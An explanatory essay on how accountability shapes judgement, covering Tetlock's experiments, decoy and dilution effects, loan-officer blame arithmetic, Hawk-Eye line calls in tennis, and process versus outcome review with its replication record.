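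Once people had taken a stand, having an audience made their thoughts simpler. Average complexity fell from 1.64 with no audience to 1.39 with an unknown one and 1.32 with a liberal one. The drop for a conservative audience was smaller and only just statistically significant. People with no audience wrote in much the same way whether they took a stand before or after writing down their thoughts, so taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they expected to defend it to someone.

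The results for conformity fit the model less well. People who wrote before rating the policies moved towards their partner's views. Their ratings were 5.49 when they expected to explain themselves to a liberal and 4.37 when they expected to explain themselves to a conservative, compared with 4.80 when they expected to explain themselves to no one. But people who rated the policies straight away hardly moved. If conformity were a way of avoiding thought, it should have appeared at least as strongly among those who had no time to think.

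Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants tried to see the issues as their partner would and adopted some of that perspective. When the researchers controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written, the audience's effect on the ratings shrank but did not disappear. Some of the conformity therefore seems to have come from thinking about the partner's side, and the rest may have been tact.

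### How much the experiment shows

Even the group with the most complex answers averaged only 2.05, about halfway between a one-sided answer and "I'm of two minds". The experiment shows that some people considered more sides of the death penalty question, but it can't show that anyone reached a better conclusion, because the question has no agreed correct answer.

A second measure was the share of a person's thoughts that fell on the side they favoured more. Someone who wrote four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would get 0.8. Among people who wrote first, the average was 0.75 for those with an unknown audience, 0.74 for those with a conservative one, and 0.82 for each of the other two groups. Most participants leaned liberal, so a conservative partner would probably disagree with them. Expecting a known opponent may therefore prompt some of the same two-sided thinking as expecting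 an unknown audience, although complexity scores were higher with the unknown audience.

People who face an unknown audience might also move to the middle of the scale, where their view is unlikely to be far from anyone's. The average stand in that group moved only from 4.80 to 4.68, with 4 as the midpoint. This doesn't suggest a general move to the middle, but it doesn't rule one out, because opposite shifts by strong liberals and strong conservatives would have partly cancelled out in the average.

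The participants who expected a conversation took it seriously. They rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for the others, and also said they were having more fun.

### Learning about the audience before or after the evidence

The written thoughts were supposedly private, but participants wrote them expecting a conversation, and some may have been rehearsing what to say. An earlier experiment by Tetlock, *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), separates thinking from reporting in a different way.

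*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a 2022 study modelled on an experiment by Tetlock, describes Tetlock's 72 participants as jurors in the case of a murder suspect, Mr Grey. Some read the evidence against Grey first, some read the evidence in his favour first, and others read a mixture. The order should not affect the verdict, but people often give too much weight to what they read first, which psychologists call the *primacy effect*. One group of participants did not have to justify their verdict to anyone. A second group learned before reading the evidence that they would have to, and a third learned this after reading it but before giving a verdict.

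The primacy effect appeared among people who did not have to justify their verdict and among those who learned late that they would have to, but not among those who learned early. According to *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), expecting to justify the verdict also improved people's memory of the evidence.

If a loan officer's decision changes when her supervisor announces a review before she opens the file, but not when the announcement comes after she has read it, then expecting questions must have changed something while she was reading. If it only made her more cautious when writing her decision, the timing would not matter, because she would know about the review by then in both cases. Better recall also suggests an effect during reading, because wanting to look careful cannot supply a fact that she never took in.

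The timing does not explain why late notice failed. People may not realise they have formed a first impression, or may realise it but no longer have the evidence in front of them. A loan officer can usually reopen the file, so late notice might help more in a bank than it did with the mock jury.

Early notice may also make people read carefully so that they can defend their judgement later. An officer who searches the accounts for anything her supervisor might bring up is thinking differently from one who skims them, but she is still trying to protect herself. The experiment also does not rule out changes in reporting, since the same person could both read the file more carefully and word her conclusion more cautiously.

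Order should not affect a verdict, so removing its influence is an improvement, but the verdict can still be wrong. Tetlock and Boettger cited another experiment that tested accuracy. In 1987, Tetlock and Kim had asked people to predict how others answered a personality test, so each prediction was either right or wrong. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and more realistic in their confidence. More complex thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. This is better evidence that accountability can improve judgement than anything in the 1989 study of political opinions.

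### When accountability should improve judgement

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock listed the conditions under which accountability is most likely to make people think hard and critically about their own judgement. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to answer for their judgement. They must not know what the audience thinks. The audience must care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached their judgement than in any particular result, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

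Early notice matters because someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion has nothing to defend. An officer who learns of the review after deciding on the baker's loan can still change her mind, but she has to admit to herself, and perhaps to others, that she was wrong.

The officer cannot simply copy her audience's views if she doesn't know them. In a workplace it is hard to keep her ignorant of them, because she learns something about her supervisor's taste from every review. After six months of his comments on missed payments, she may refuse anyone who has missed one and think less about the rest of the file. If the model is right, his reviews would then lead her to conform instead of questioning her own judgement as she once did, even though he reads the files exactly as before. A one-hour experiment with a stranger cannot show this decline.

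If the supervisor mainly wants the branch to reach its lending target, the officer will prepare arguments about the target. A supervisor who wants accurate judgements gives her a reason to look for her own mistakes. It also helps if the supervisor is interested in how she decided, because she can control how carefully she reads the accounts but not whether a recession closes the bakery.

An officer needs better reasons when she thinks her supervisor knows enough to judge them. If she thinks he cannot read a balance sheet, she only needs a page that looks thorough. Whether she tries at all also depends on whether she considers the review legitimate. If she thinks the questions are prying, or an excuse to get rid of her, she may give the minimum answer or resist the review altogether.

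In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He also said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

Even an ideal audience can correct only some kinds of mistake. Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to help when people's mistakes came from inattention and they could do better just by paying closer attention to the information they had. An officer who never learned to read a cash-flow statement will not learn how just because her supervisor will review her decision.

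Some cases are also hard for everyone. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of intelligence analysts who have to work out which countries are secretly spreading nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look guilty and some guilty ones look innocent. Pressure can only change whether the analysts prefer to risk a false alarm or a missed threat. It can't help them tell these countries apart on the evidence they have. More attention can even do harm, as when accountable people give weight to irrelevant details, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

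In the same chapter, Tetlock and Mellers warned about known audiences. If politicians have complete control over intelligence agencies, analysts may be afraid to tell them anything unwelcome, and the politicians would then be reading their own opinions back as expert advice. But Tetlock and Mellers did not want analysts to be wholly independent either, because analysts who answered only to their colleagues might end up writing only for them.

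### Later tests and replications

Researchers have studied accountability extensively since the 1980s, but mostly in settings like Tetlock's. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments in 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. Drawing on that review, the 2022 study modelled on Tetlock's mock jury reports that 83% of this research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. The effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals, so an effect measured in undergraduates is probably larger than the effect on a loan officer would be.

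The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide, though some of the extra time may go into polishing their reasons.

There is less research in organisations. Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical articles published since 1998 that were set in organisations. Most of them examined how accountability combined with another factor, such as a person's temperament or an abusive boss, and the results were mixed. Hall and colleagues noted that earlier work had linked accountability both to greater job satisfaction and to more tension at work.

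*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* is the most direct test of whether the mock-jury result holds for professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Half suggested guilt and half suggested innocence. Participants could not take notes or return to earlier items. They then estimated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and explained their estimate from memory.

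In the first two samples, 86 students and 77 professional regulators, a sentence telling participants that someone would assess their judgement made no difference. The debriefings suggested that some of them had missed or disregarded it. If so, they never felt accountable, and the result reveals little about people who do. In a third sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the accountable participants instead expected to explain their judgement face to face to colleagues and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the others.

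The explanation for the first two results is plausible, since accountability depends on people believing they will have to explain their judgement. But strengthening a treatment after it has failed also gives a study another chance to find an effect, and the samples were small. The result from the third sample therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

Coders recorded whether participants merely listed their points or weighed them against each other in connected reasoning, which is the study's closest measure to integrative complexity. Accountability had no significant effect on this measure, even in the third sample. Expecting questions seems to have made these professionals more careful with the facts without making their reasoning more connected.

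The studies also involved different biases. Tetlock's participants gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, whereas the students and regulators gave too much weight to what they read last. Tetlock had made people think for two minutes before they recalled the evidence, while the later participants made their judgement immediately, with the final items fresh in their minds. The 2022 abstract lists the absence of this *recency* bias among the benefits of accountability, which would usefully extend Tetlock's finding but does not replicate it.

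Other work with professionals fits the less flattering parts of the model. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to conform to an audience whose views they knew, by emphasising whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

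A study described by the Mendoza School of Business is relevant to defensive bolstering. The researchers examined decisions by US Supreme Court justices that the court later revisited in similar cases, as well as managers' memories of their own decisions and hypothetical scenarios. They suggested that adding accountability may help less once a person has given in to a bias, possibly because of pride. The pride explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

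In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested whether people who have to justify how they judge switch from remembering similar past cases to combining the evidence by a rule. They found no effect on strategy or accuracy. This matters for experienced staff, who may recognise a bad loan because it resembles an earlier one. Having to explain themselves could push them away from a method that works, but the experiment showed no such shift.

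None of these later studies repeats the comparisons on which the model most depends. The third sample in the 2022 study had a single accountability condition, so it did not compare early notice with late notice. It also did not test the effect of people committing themselves before they set out their thoughts, which Tetlock and colleagues varied in 1989. The 1983 result comes from 72 people split across nine combinations of timing and evidence order, or about eight in each. The claim that accountability makes people take more time has far broader support than the claim about when it makes them more self-critical. A large repeat of both comparisons, with the analysis fixed in advance, would do more to settle the second claim than another experiment on a new bias.

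### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

Participants in Tetlock's experiment either knew the audience's views or didn't, but people outside the laboratory often guess them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them than when they believe a person is.

A job applicant who learns that software will score her answers usually doesn't know what earns a high score. If she assumes that a computer must score logic highly, she may describe herself as methodical and leave out that she is good at calming angry customers. She is conforming to her own guess about her audience's views. The employer may have set up the software to give higher scores for the skill she left out.

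An applicant's guess about what the assessor values also affects what the employer can learn. Suppose a company interviews half its applicants in person and has an AI assess the rest, and the second group seems more analytical. This could happen even if the two groups were identical, because applicants may change their answers to suit the assessor they imagine. The result also wouldn't show that the second group will work more analytically once hired, since describing oneself as methodical is much easier than being methodical.

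## Choosing the option that is easiest to defend

Suppose the loan officer can make one more loan this month and has two applicants. A dentist who wants to refit her surgery has ten years of accounts and a house to pledge. A young cook who wants to open a lunch counter has little on paper, but he knows the cost of every dish he plans to sell. The officer thinks the cook is a slightly better bet. She lends to him if nobody will read the files, but if her supervisor will question her, she may lend to the dentist, because ten years of accounts are easier to defend as a reason than the cook's knowledge of his costs.

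The general claim is that when people must give reasons, an option gains or loses support according to how easy it is to defend, apart from how good it is. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People are often unsure which option is best.
2. They expect someone to judge the choice, and they care about the verdict.
3. How easy an option is to defend depends partly on things that don't make it any better, such as whether a stranger can check the reasons for it or whether a mistake would ever come to light.
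4. When people are unsure, they let ease of defence influence the choice.

The claim is hard to test because good options are usually easy to defend. Someone who buys a loaf because it tastes better can easily explain the choice. A test needs a case in which an option becomes easier to defend while its quality stays the same.

### Decoys and middle options

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 marketing students to make simple shopping decisions. They chose among products that differed in two respects, and he varied which other products were available.

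| Options on offer | Option to watch | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer rated 65, $2.80 beer rated 75 | $2.80 beer | 69% |
| The same two, plus a $3.10 beer rated 75 | $2.80 beer | 77% |
| The same two, plus a $2.20 beer rated 65 | $2.80 beer | 55% |
| Calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions | 16 functions | 48% |
| Calculators with 16, 24 and 32 functions | 16 functions | 26% |

The $3.10 beer is a decoy. It costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better, so hardly anyone should want it, but it makes the $2.80 beer look better by comparison. The $2.20 beer does the same for the $1.90 one. The *attraction effect* is the increase in an option's popularity when a clearly worse decoy is added. The decoy doesn't change the price or quality of the original beers, so it should not make either of them more popular.

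The calculator choices show the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle. Calculators with more functions were also more likely to need a repair in the first two years, with the chance rising from 1% for the 8-function model to 7% for the 32-function model. Someone who prefers 16 functions to 24 presumably also prefers 16 to 32, so the 16-function model should have kept at least its 48% share. But when the 32-function model replaced the 8-function one, the 16-function model's share nearly halved.

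Simonson also varied whether the students expected to answer for their choices. He told one group that a booklet would list their choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. He promised the others complete confidentiality. Among the students promised confidentiality, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy was inferior to it and 57% when the decoy was inferior to the cheaper beer, a swing of 10 percentage points. Among those who expected to justify their choices, the shares were 87% and 53%, a swing of 34 points. Averaged across the two beers and two cars Simonson tested, the swing was 17 points larger in the group that expected to justify its choices.

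His statistical model, which allowed for how much each student said the products' features mattered, gave a similar result. A decoy that was worse than an option multiplied the odds of students choosing that option by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and by about 5 when students expected to justify them.

When the decoy favored the cheap beer, that beer's share was almost the same in both groups, at 44% and 42%. Simonson suggested that students expected their classmates to think better of them for choosing the higher-quality beer, which would have cancelled the decoy's effect.

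The evidence that expecting to justify a choice strengthens the compromise effect is weaker. In a pilot study with 147 students, this expectation strengthened the preference for the middle option. In the main study, the average difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. The instructions may have been too weak, since students told they might have to justify their choices rated the likelihood at only 4.2 out of 10. The difference was significant at Simonson's own university, where the instructions seem to have worked better, but singling out one campus after the overall result was not significant provides much weaker evidence than a new experiment would.

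Another study by Simonson suggests a further reason for the difference. He asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would receive particular choices. They thought an option that beat a decoy would be easier to justify and would attract less criticism, while a middle option would attract less criticism but be no easier to justify. Some described people who always pick the middle as "wishy washy".

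An option can be "easy to defend" because there is a good argument for it or because nobody is likely to attack it. A loan officer who expects to discuss a loan at length with her supervisor needs a good argument for it, but if her supervisor only skims the files for anything odd, she needs a loan that doesn't stand out.

### Why a reason can outweigh a preference

Both effects also appeared among students who had been promised confidentiality, so an audience cannot fully explain them. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed in *Reason-based choice* (1993) that people often look for or construct reasons to resolve the conflict in a choice and to justify it to themselves as well as to others. A student torn between price and quality can use the decoy as a reason to pick one option even if nobody will ask about the choice.

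Students who expect an audience need reasons that the audience will accept. "I care more about price" won't persuade a classmate who cares more about quality, but "It costs less than that one and is just as good" works whatever the classmate's tastes. When students don't know what their audience likes, the comparison with the decoy is one of the few arguments they can be sure of.

If people use such reasons only to break ties, they lose little, because the options are nearly equally good. Simonson's last study suggests that such reasons sometimes also override a clear preference. Graduate students rated how much each feature mattered to them, then thought aloud while choosing. One student rated distance to a supermarket 10 out of 10 and variety 4, and first chose the nearest shop. The student then noticed that the third shop was both closer and better stocked than the second, and switched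 to the third, even though it was farther away than the first.

Among students who chose an option that was clearly better than a decoy, Simonson compared those who began by saying that one feature was more important with those who did not. The second group talked for longer and were more likely to weigh advantages against disadvantages, but only 39% of their choices agreed with their own earlier ratings, compared with 82% in the first group. The ratings are a rough guide to what people want, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, careful deliberation evidently did not protect people from the decoy. Tetlock expected people to criticize their own reasoning in advance when they faced an audience whose views they did not know, but this may make them think harder without leading them to a better choice.

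In these experiments, students made imaginary purchases, choosing between two or three options described by two features each. Simonson cited other experiments in which people played gambles for real money and still favoured gambles that beat a decoy, but those experiments do not show how having to justify a choice changes it. A loan application has far more than two features, and a loan officer may rarely see one applicant who beats another on all of them.

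### Giving weight to facts that don't matter

People can also make a judgement easier to defend by showing that they used all the information they were given. This is a problem when some of it is irrelevant. People who know only that a student studies 31 hours a week will probably predict that he gets high grades. If they then learn that he plays tennis and is cheerful, they will tend to predict something closer to average, although neither fact is relevant to his grades. This is called the dilution effect because irrelevant facts dilute the influence of a relevant one.

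Tetlock and Boettger tested whether accountability makes dilution worse. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, on a scale where the average was 3.0. Some participants expected a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions, and others believed nobody could trace their answers. The table shows how far the average prediction was above 3.0 when Robert studied 31 hours and below 3.0 when he studied 3 hours.

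| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and further facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the prediction by 0.26 when participants were not accountable and by 0.51 when they were. For a Robert who studied 31 hours, they would have lowered the accountable participants' prediction from about 3.6 to about 3.1, close to what those participants would have predicted knowing nothing about him. A second task, judging how likely a man was to be a child abuser, gave a similar result.

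Accountable participants made slightly more extreme predictions than the others when they knew only the study hours, and also when they had further evidence pointing the same way. Sticking to the safe middle of the scale therefore cannot fully explain their milder predictions elsewhere, since it would have made their predictions milder in these two cases too.

The participants' written thoughts suggest that they had been trying too hard. One took Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. When given irrelevant facts, accountable participants scored higher on integrative complexity, the measure from Tetlock's 1989 opinion experiment, and people with higher scores made milder predictions. Complexity seems to explain only part of the effect of accountability,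 since much of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for it.

### Is it a mistake to use every fact?

People usually mention things because they are relevant, and the philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as one of the norms of conversation. If a colleague describing a job candidate adds that he plays tennis, a listener may reasonably wonder what tennis has to do with the job. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledged that their participants may have assumed the researchers would not supply useless facts, particularly if they expected to discuss those facts with a researcher afterwards. In that case, the stronger dilution effect would partly be a demand characteristic.

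The researchers had told participants that they might or might not find the information useful. This weakens the defence but does not defeat it, because people may take such a remark as politeness.

A more serious difficulty is that a person can believe a fact is relevant without knowing what grades it suggests. To move towards the average, a participant would have to treat tennis as a sign of average grades. When the researchers asked a separate group of students about that interpretation, more than 80% rated the facts as having no value for the prediction. But those students sorted the facts one at a time, and someone trying to make sense of a whole description might read more into them.

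Tetlock and Boettger also pointed to earlier experiments about drawing marbles from bags, where probability theory gives the right answer and dilution looks like a plain error. In other settings, whether dilution is an error depends on how the facts were selected. If the supervisor picks out three facts for the loan officer, she has some reason to think he considers them important. But if an application form asks everyone about their hobbies, she learns nothing from seeing hobbies in the file, and she would be wrong to let them soften her view of a bad credit record.

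*Do the Right Thing*, a study published in Marketing Science in 1999, found that accountable people handled weak evidence better. In a simulated meeting, advertising staff first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. When the research was a poor guide, accountable staff relied more on their own judgement. As professionals, they had their own assessment of the advertisements to use instead, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's undergraduates knew nothing about Robert beyond what they had read.

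The advertising staff also differed over which evidence was easier to defend. When held accountable, the research and account departments gave the research data more weight and the creative department gave it less. Each group moved towards the style of decision its superiors favoured. Both groups saw the same kind of evidence about the same kind of advertisements, so they can both have moved towards the correct weight only if the first had been giving the data too little weight and the second too much. Accountability also made the staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. An agency that asks both groups to justify themselves in the same meeting may find agreement harder to reach.

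### Reasons and tastes

Having to give reasons might affect a choice even when nobody will challenge those reasons. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler compared students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less than students who had not. In a second study, on choosing college courses, analysing reasons also moved students away from expert opinion.

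One explanation is that people mention what is easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumps, and then adjust their preference to match. The loan officer could likewise give too little weight to an impression of the cook if the form has boxes for collateral and years of trading but none for how well an applicant knows his business. Yet agreement with experts is a debatable standard for jam, since a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Repayment is a better standard for loans, and an impression that feels right may predict it poorly.

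### When only one kind of mistake brings blame

How easy a choice is to defend also depends on which mistakes people will notice. A loan officer can err by approving a loan that defaults or by refusing one that the applicant would have repaid. Here *c*₁ is the cost of a bad approval, *c*₂ is the cost of a bad refusal, and *p* is the probability that the applicant will default.

If she approves, she expects a cost of *p* times *c*₁. If she refuses, she expects a cost of (1 − *p*) times *c*₂, because 1 − *p* is the probability that the applicant would have repaid. She should approve when the first amount is smaller:

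$$p\,c_1 < (1-p)\,c_2 \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

Suppose a loan officer gives equal weight, 1 each, to approving a loan that defaults and refusing one that would have been repaid. The highest default probability she accepts is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so she approves anyone more likely to repay than to default. If her supervisor reviews only approved loans that go bad, the bank's losses from each mistake stay the same, but blame raises the weight she gives a bad approval from 1 to 4. She then approves only applicants whose default probability is below 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

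If a baker has a 30% chance of default, approving the loan has an expected cost to the bank of 0.3 and refusing it has one of 0.7, so the bank would want the officer to approve. For the officer, the expected cost of approving rises to 1.2 while that of refusing stays at 0.7, so she refuses. She will also refuse every other applicant whose chance of default is between 20% and 50%, although the bank would want them approved. She may still be estimating every probability correctly.

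Most lenders would start from a much lower limit than 0.5, because a default can lose the whole sum lent, while refusing a good loan loses only the profit. If a default costs ten times as much as a missed good loan, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Multiplying the cost of default by four lowers the limit to 1/41, or about 2.4%. If the supervisor could blame her equally for refusing good loans, both costs would rise fourfold and the limit would stay the same, because it depends only on their ratio. She would, however, have more reason to get each case right.

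The bank can't easily arrange this, because it never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. That also makes the arithmetic hard to test on loans. A test requires a job in which someone can find out whether a decision was right, whichever way it went, and in which review makes one kind of mistake more unpleasant than the other.

### Tennis officials and the line

Line calls in professional tennis meet both conditions. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials make their call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a challenge shows that they were wrong, a screen in the stadium displays the mistake and the call changes. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot et al., 2024) compares 109 men's matches from before players could challenge with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye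 also recorded the earlier matches, so the researchers could check calls from both periods, including unchallenged ones.

Wrongly calling a ball "out" causes more trouble than wrongly calling it "in". If officials call a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally gets the point. If they wrongly call it "out", they stop a rally that should have gone on. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. An official who wants to avoid a dispute should therefore call more doubtful balls "in".

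The officials did call more close balls "in". The table shows their mistakes before any correction and without adjustment for differences between the matches.

| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of a line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called "in" | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrongly called "out" | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 |

After adjusting for factors such as ball speed and tournament stage, the researchers estimated that the total fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true change could be zero. There is no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes.

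The mix of mistakes changed more close to the line. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside it, less than a third of a ball's width, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own. The fall was clearer for balls landing 20 to 40 mm inside, at 7.7 points. Taken together, the three estimates show a statistically significant shift from wrong "out" calls to wrong "in" calls.

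The blame formula predicts this shift. Here *p* is the official's estimate of the chance that the ball was out, *c*₁ is the penalty for a wrong "in" and *c*₂ is the penalty for a wrong "out". If both penalties are 1, the official calls the ball "in" whenever *p* is below 0.5. If the prospect of an argument raises the penalty for a wrong "out" to 1.5, the threshold rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. These penalties are invented, since nobody measured how much officials dislike an argument.

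Officials shifted toward calling balls "in", even though wrong "in" calls were more likely to be overturned. Within 100 mm of the line, players' challenges overturned 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. The chance of being caught therefore cannot explain the shift by itself. If officials cared only about being overturned, they would have to find a reversed "out" call at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call. That is possible, given the extra ruling a reversed "out" call requires, but the explanation then depends on how unpleasant each reversal is as well as how likely.

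Officials' behaviour within matches offers some support for the idea that they feared blame. After a public reversal, their later close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. The shift was larger after a wrong "out" than after a wrong "in", although this difference was clearest when the researchers assumed that each further reversal had the same effect. Officials might also have been learning where they tended to misjudge the ball, which would produce a similar pattern even if they didn't fear blame.

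The comparison between periods also has weaknesses, because tournaments did not adopt review at random and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift fell from 14.5 points to about 10 and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official from the time told them that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls "in", which removes one rival explanation but not all of them.

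Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed more than a million baseball pitches from 2009 to 2011, long before players could challenge ball and strike calls. When a batter already had two strikes, so that a third would put him out, umpires were up to 19 percentage points less likely to call a strike on pitches at the corners of the strike zone. The official strike zone does not change with the number of strikes, so umpires were responding to something besides where the ball went. They may have feared blame for a decisive mistake, or disliked deciding the contest themselves.

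Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. Early that season, 9.6% of batters walked, up from 8.4% the year before, and umpires seemed to be calling fewer strikes, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026). But the league had also made the official strike zone smaller, which would lead to fewer strikes even if umpires didn't fear being overturned.

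### When the defensible choice is the better one

The tennis results can also support a more favourable view of review. Before review was introduced, officials wrongly called balls "out" much more often than they wrongly called them "in", possibly because of how people perceive fast-moving objects. With review, the two mistakes were almost equally common. Officials' wish to avoid an awkward "out" call may have offset part of the earlier bias, and the total number of mistakes, if anything, fell.

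Only some kinds of call improved. For balls hit during a rally, the estimated rate of mistakes within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points. Serves, which travel almost twice as fast, showed no overall change, and for serves within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Officials can watch a slower ball more carefully, but when they can't see whether a ball was in or out, a new preference for one call may only make them wrong more often.

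Whether the new mix is an improvement also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Almog and colleagues compared the value of review, after Hawk-Eye's corrections, under the calls officials actually made with its value if officials had not changed their calls. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, the change in officials' behaviour made review more valuable. If an uncorrected wrong "in" matters more than about four times as much as an uncorrected wrong "out", the change made review less valuable, even though there were fewer mistakes.

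A broader argument for defensible choices is that other people can check the reasons for them. If a cook applies for a loan, the loan officer's supervisor can look up a missed payment, but he can't look up the officer's feeling that the cook will do well. That feeling may come from experience, or from the cook's resemblance to the officer's nephew. Requiring a reason that someone else can test will sometimes exclude real knowledge, but it also makes favouritism harder to hide.

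Some of the studies that show harm from having to justify a choice also suggest benefits. Simonson's figures imply that about 5% of the students whose choices were confidential chose the decoy, on average across the beer and car choices, compared with 1.5% of those who expected to justify themselves. He did not test this difference, but it suggests that expecting to explain a choice helped people avoid options that were plainly worse. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, accountable participants made more use of both relevant and irrelevant extra facts. If most of a loan file is relevant, an officer who tries to use all of it may do better than one who stops at the first page.

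This argument for justification is strongest when the same feature makes an option both good and easy to defend. A long record of repaid debts, for example, helps an applicant's case and makes repayment more likely. The argument is weaker when an option looks good only beside a decoy, and it fails when the officer refuses sound loans because nobody reviews refusals. Even then, the written reasons may be entirely true. The baker does have a 30% chance of default, and a supervisor who read her file would find an accurate estimate and a sensible-sounding refusal.

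## Whether the reviewer sees the decision, the reasoning or the result

The supervisor who reads the refused baker's file sees the loan officer's reasons as well as her decision. He could instead ask for a weekly list of approvals and refusals, or wait two years and look only at which borrowers had repaid. She would have to do something different to satisfy him in each case.

*Process accountability* means having to answer for how you reached a decision. The officer expects her supervisor to ask what she checked and how she weighed it, and to judge her answers whether or not the borrower repays. Under *outcome accountability*, she has to answer for how the decision turned out, so the supervisor counts defaults and does not consider how she chose.

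In *decision-only review*, the supervisor sees which option the officer chose, but not her reasons or the result. He can only compare her choice with what he expected a good officer to do. Under the stricter definitions, this is not accountability because she never explains her choice, but she still expects his approval or disapproval.

Process accountability varies in strictness. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a range from rules for every step of a job to an open request for reasons. Laboratory experiments mostly use the open request.

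### Why process accountability came to look better

Much of the case for judging people on their process came from research on sunk costs, which is money that no later decision can recover. Suppose a bank's loan officer approved a $50,000 loan to a restaurant that is now failing, and the owner asks for $20,000 more. The officer should ask what the extra $20,000 will bring in. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment if she lends it mainly because she approved the first loan.

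In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared several ways of preventing escalation. People who expected their decision process to be judged put less money into a failing course of action, while people who expected the outcome to be judged tended to put in more. A plausible reason is that if the supervisor counts only defaults, the officer can be proved right only by rescuing the restaurant. If he judges her method, she can stop lending and get credit for noticing the trouble.

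According to the literature review in de Langhe's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found in 1996 that process-accountable people made more consistent and better calibrated judgements than outcome-accountable people. If someone is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to swing. But their process-accountable participants also made more use of irrelevant information, much as Tetlock and Boettger's did.

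De Langhe also described a 1986 experiment in which people predicted whether students had graduated with honours from their grades in three courses. The researchers told them that a simple rule, guessing "honours" for students with two or three A's, would be right 70% of the time. People who were evaluated and paid for accuracy abandoned the rule more often than the others and did worse. They may have been looking for a better rule when the outcomes were mostly chance.

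The sunk-cost result has not held up well. FORRT's replication database entry *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and their second used more participants and a stronger form of accountability. Neither found any effect of accountability. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments in which neither process nor outcome accountability changed people's tendency to avoid losses.

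Escalation is hard to produce reliably. A study of 365 people, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), tried to repeat the 1976 experiment that first demonstrated it, but found that participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original result. If participants do not escalate, process accountability has no escalation to correct, so the sunk-cost experiments are a weak basis for preferring one kind of review to another.

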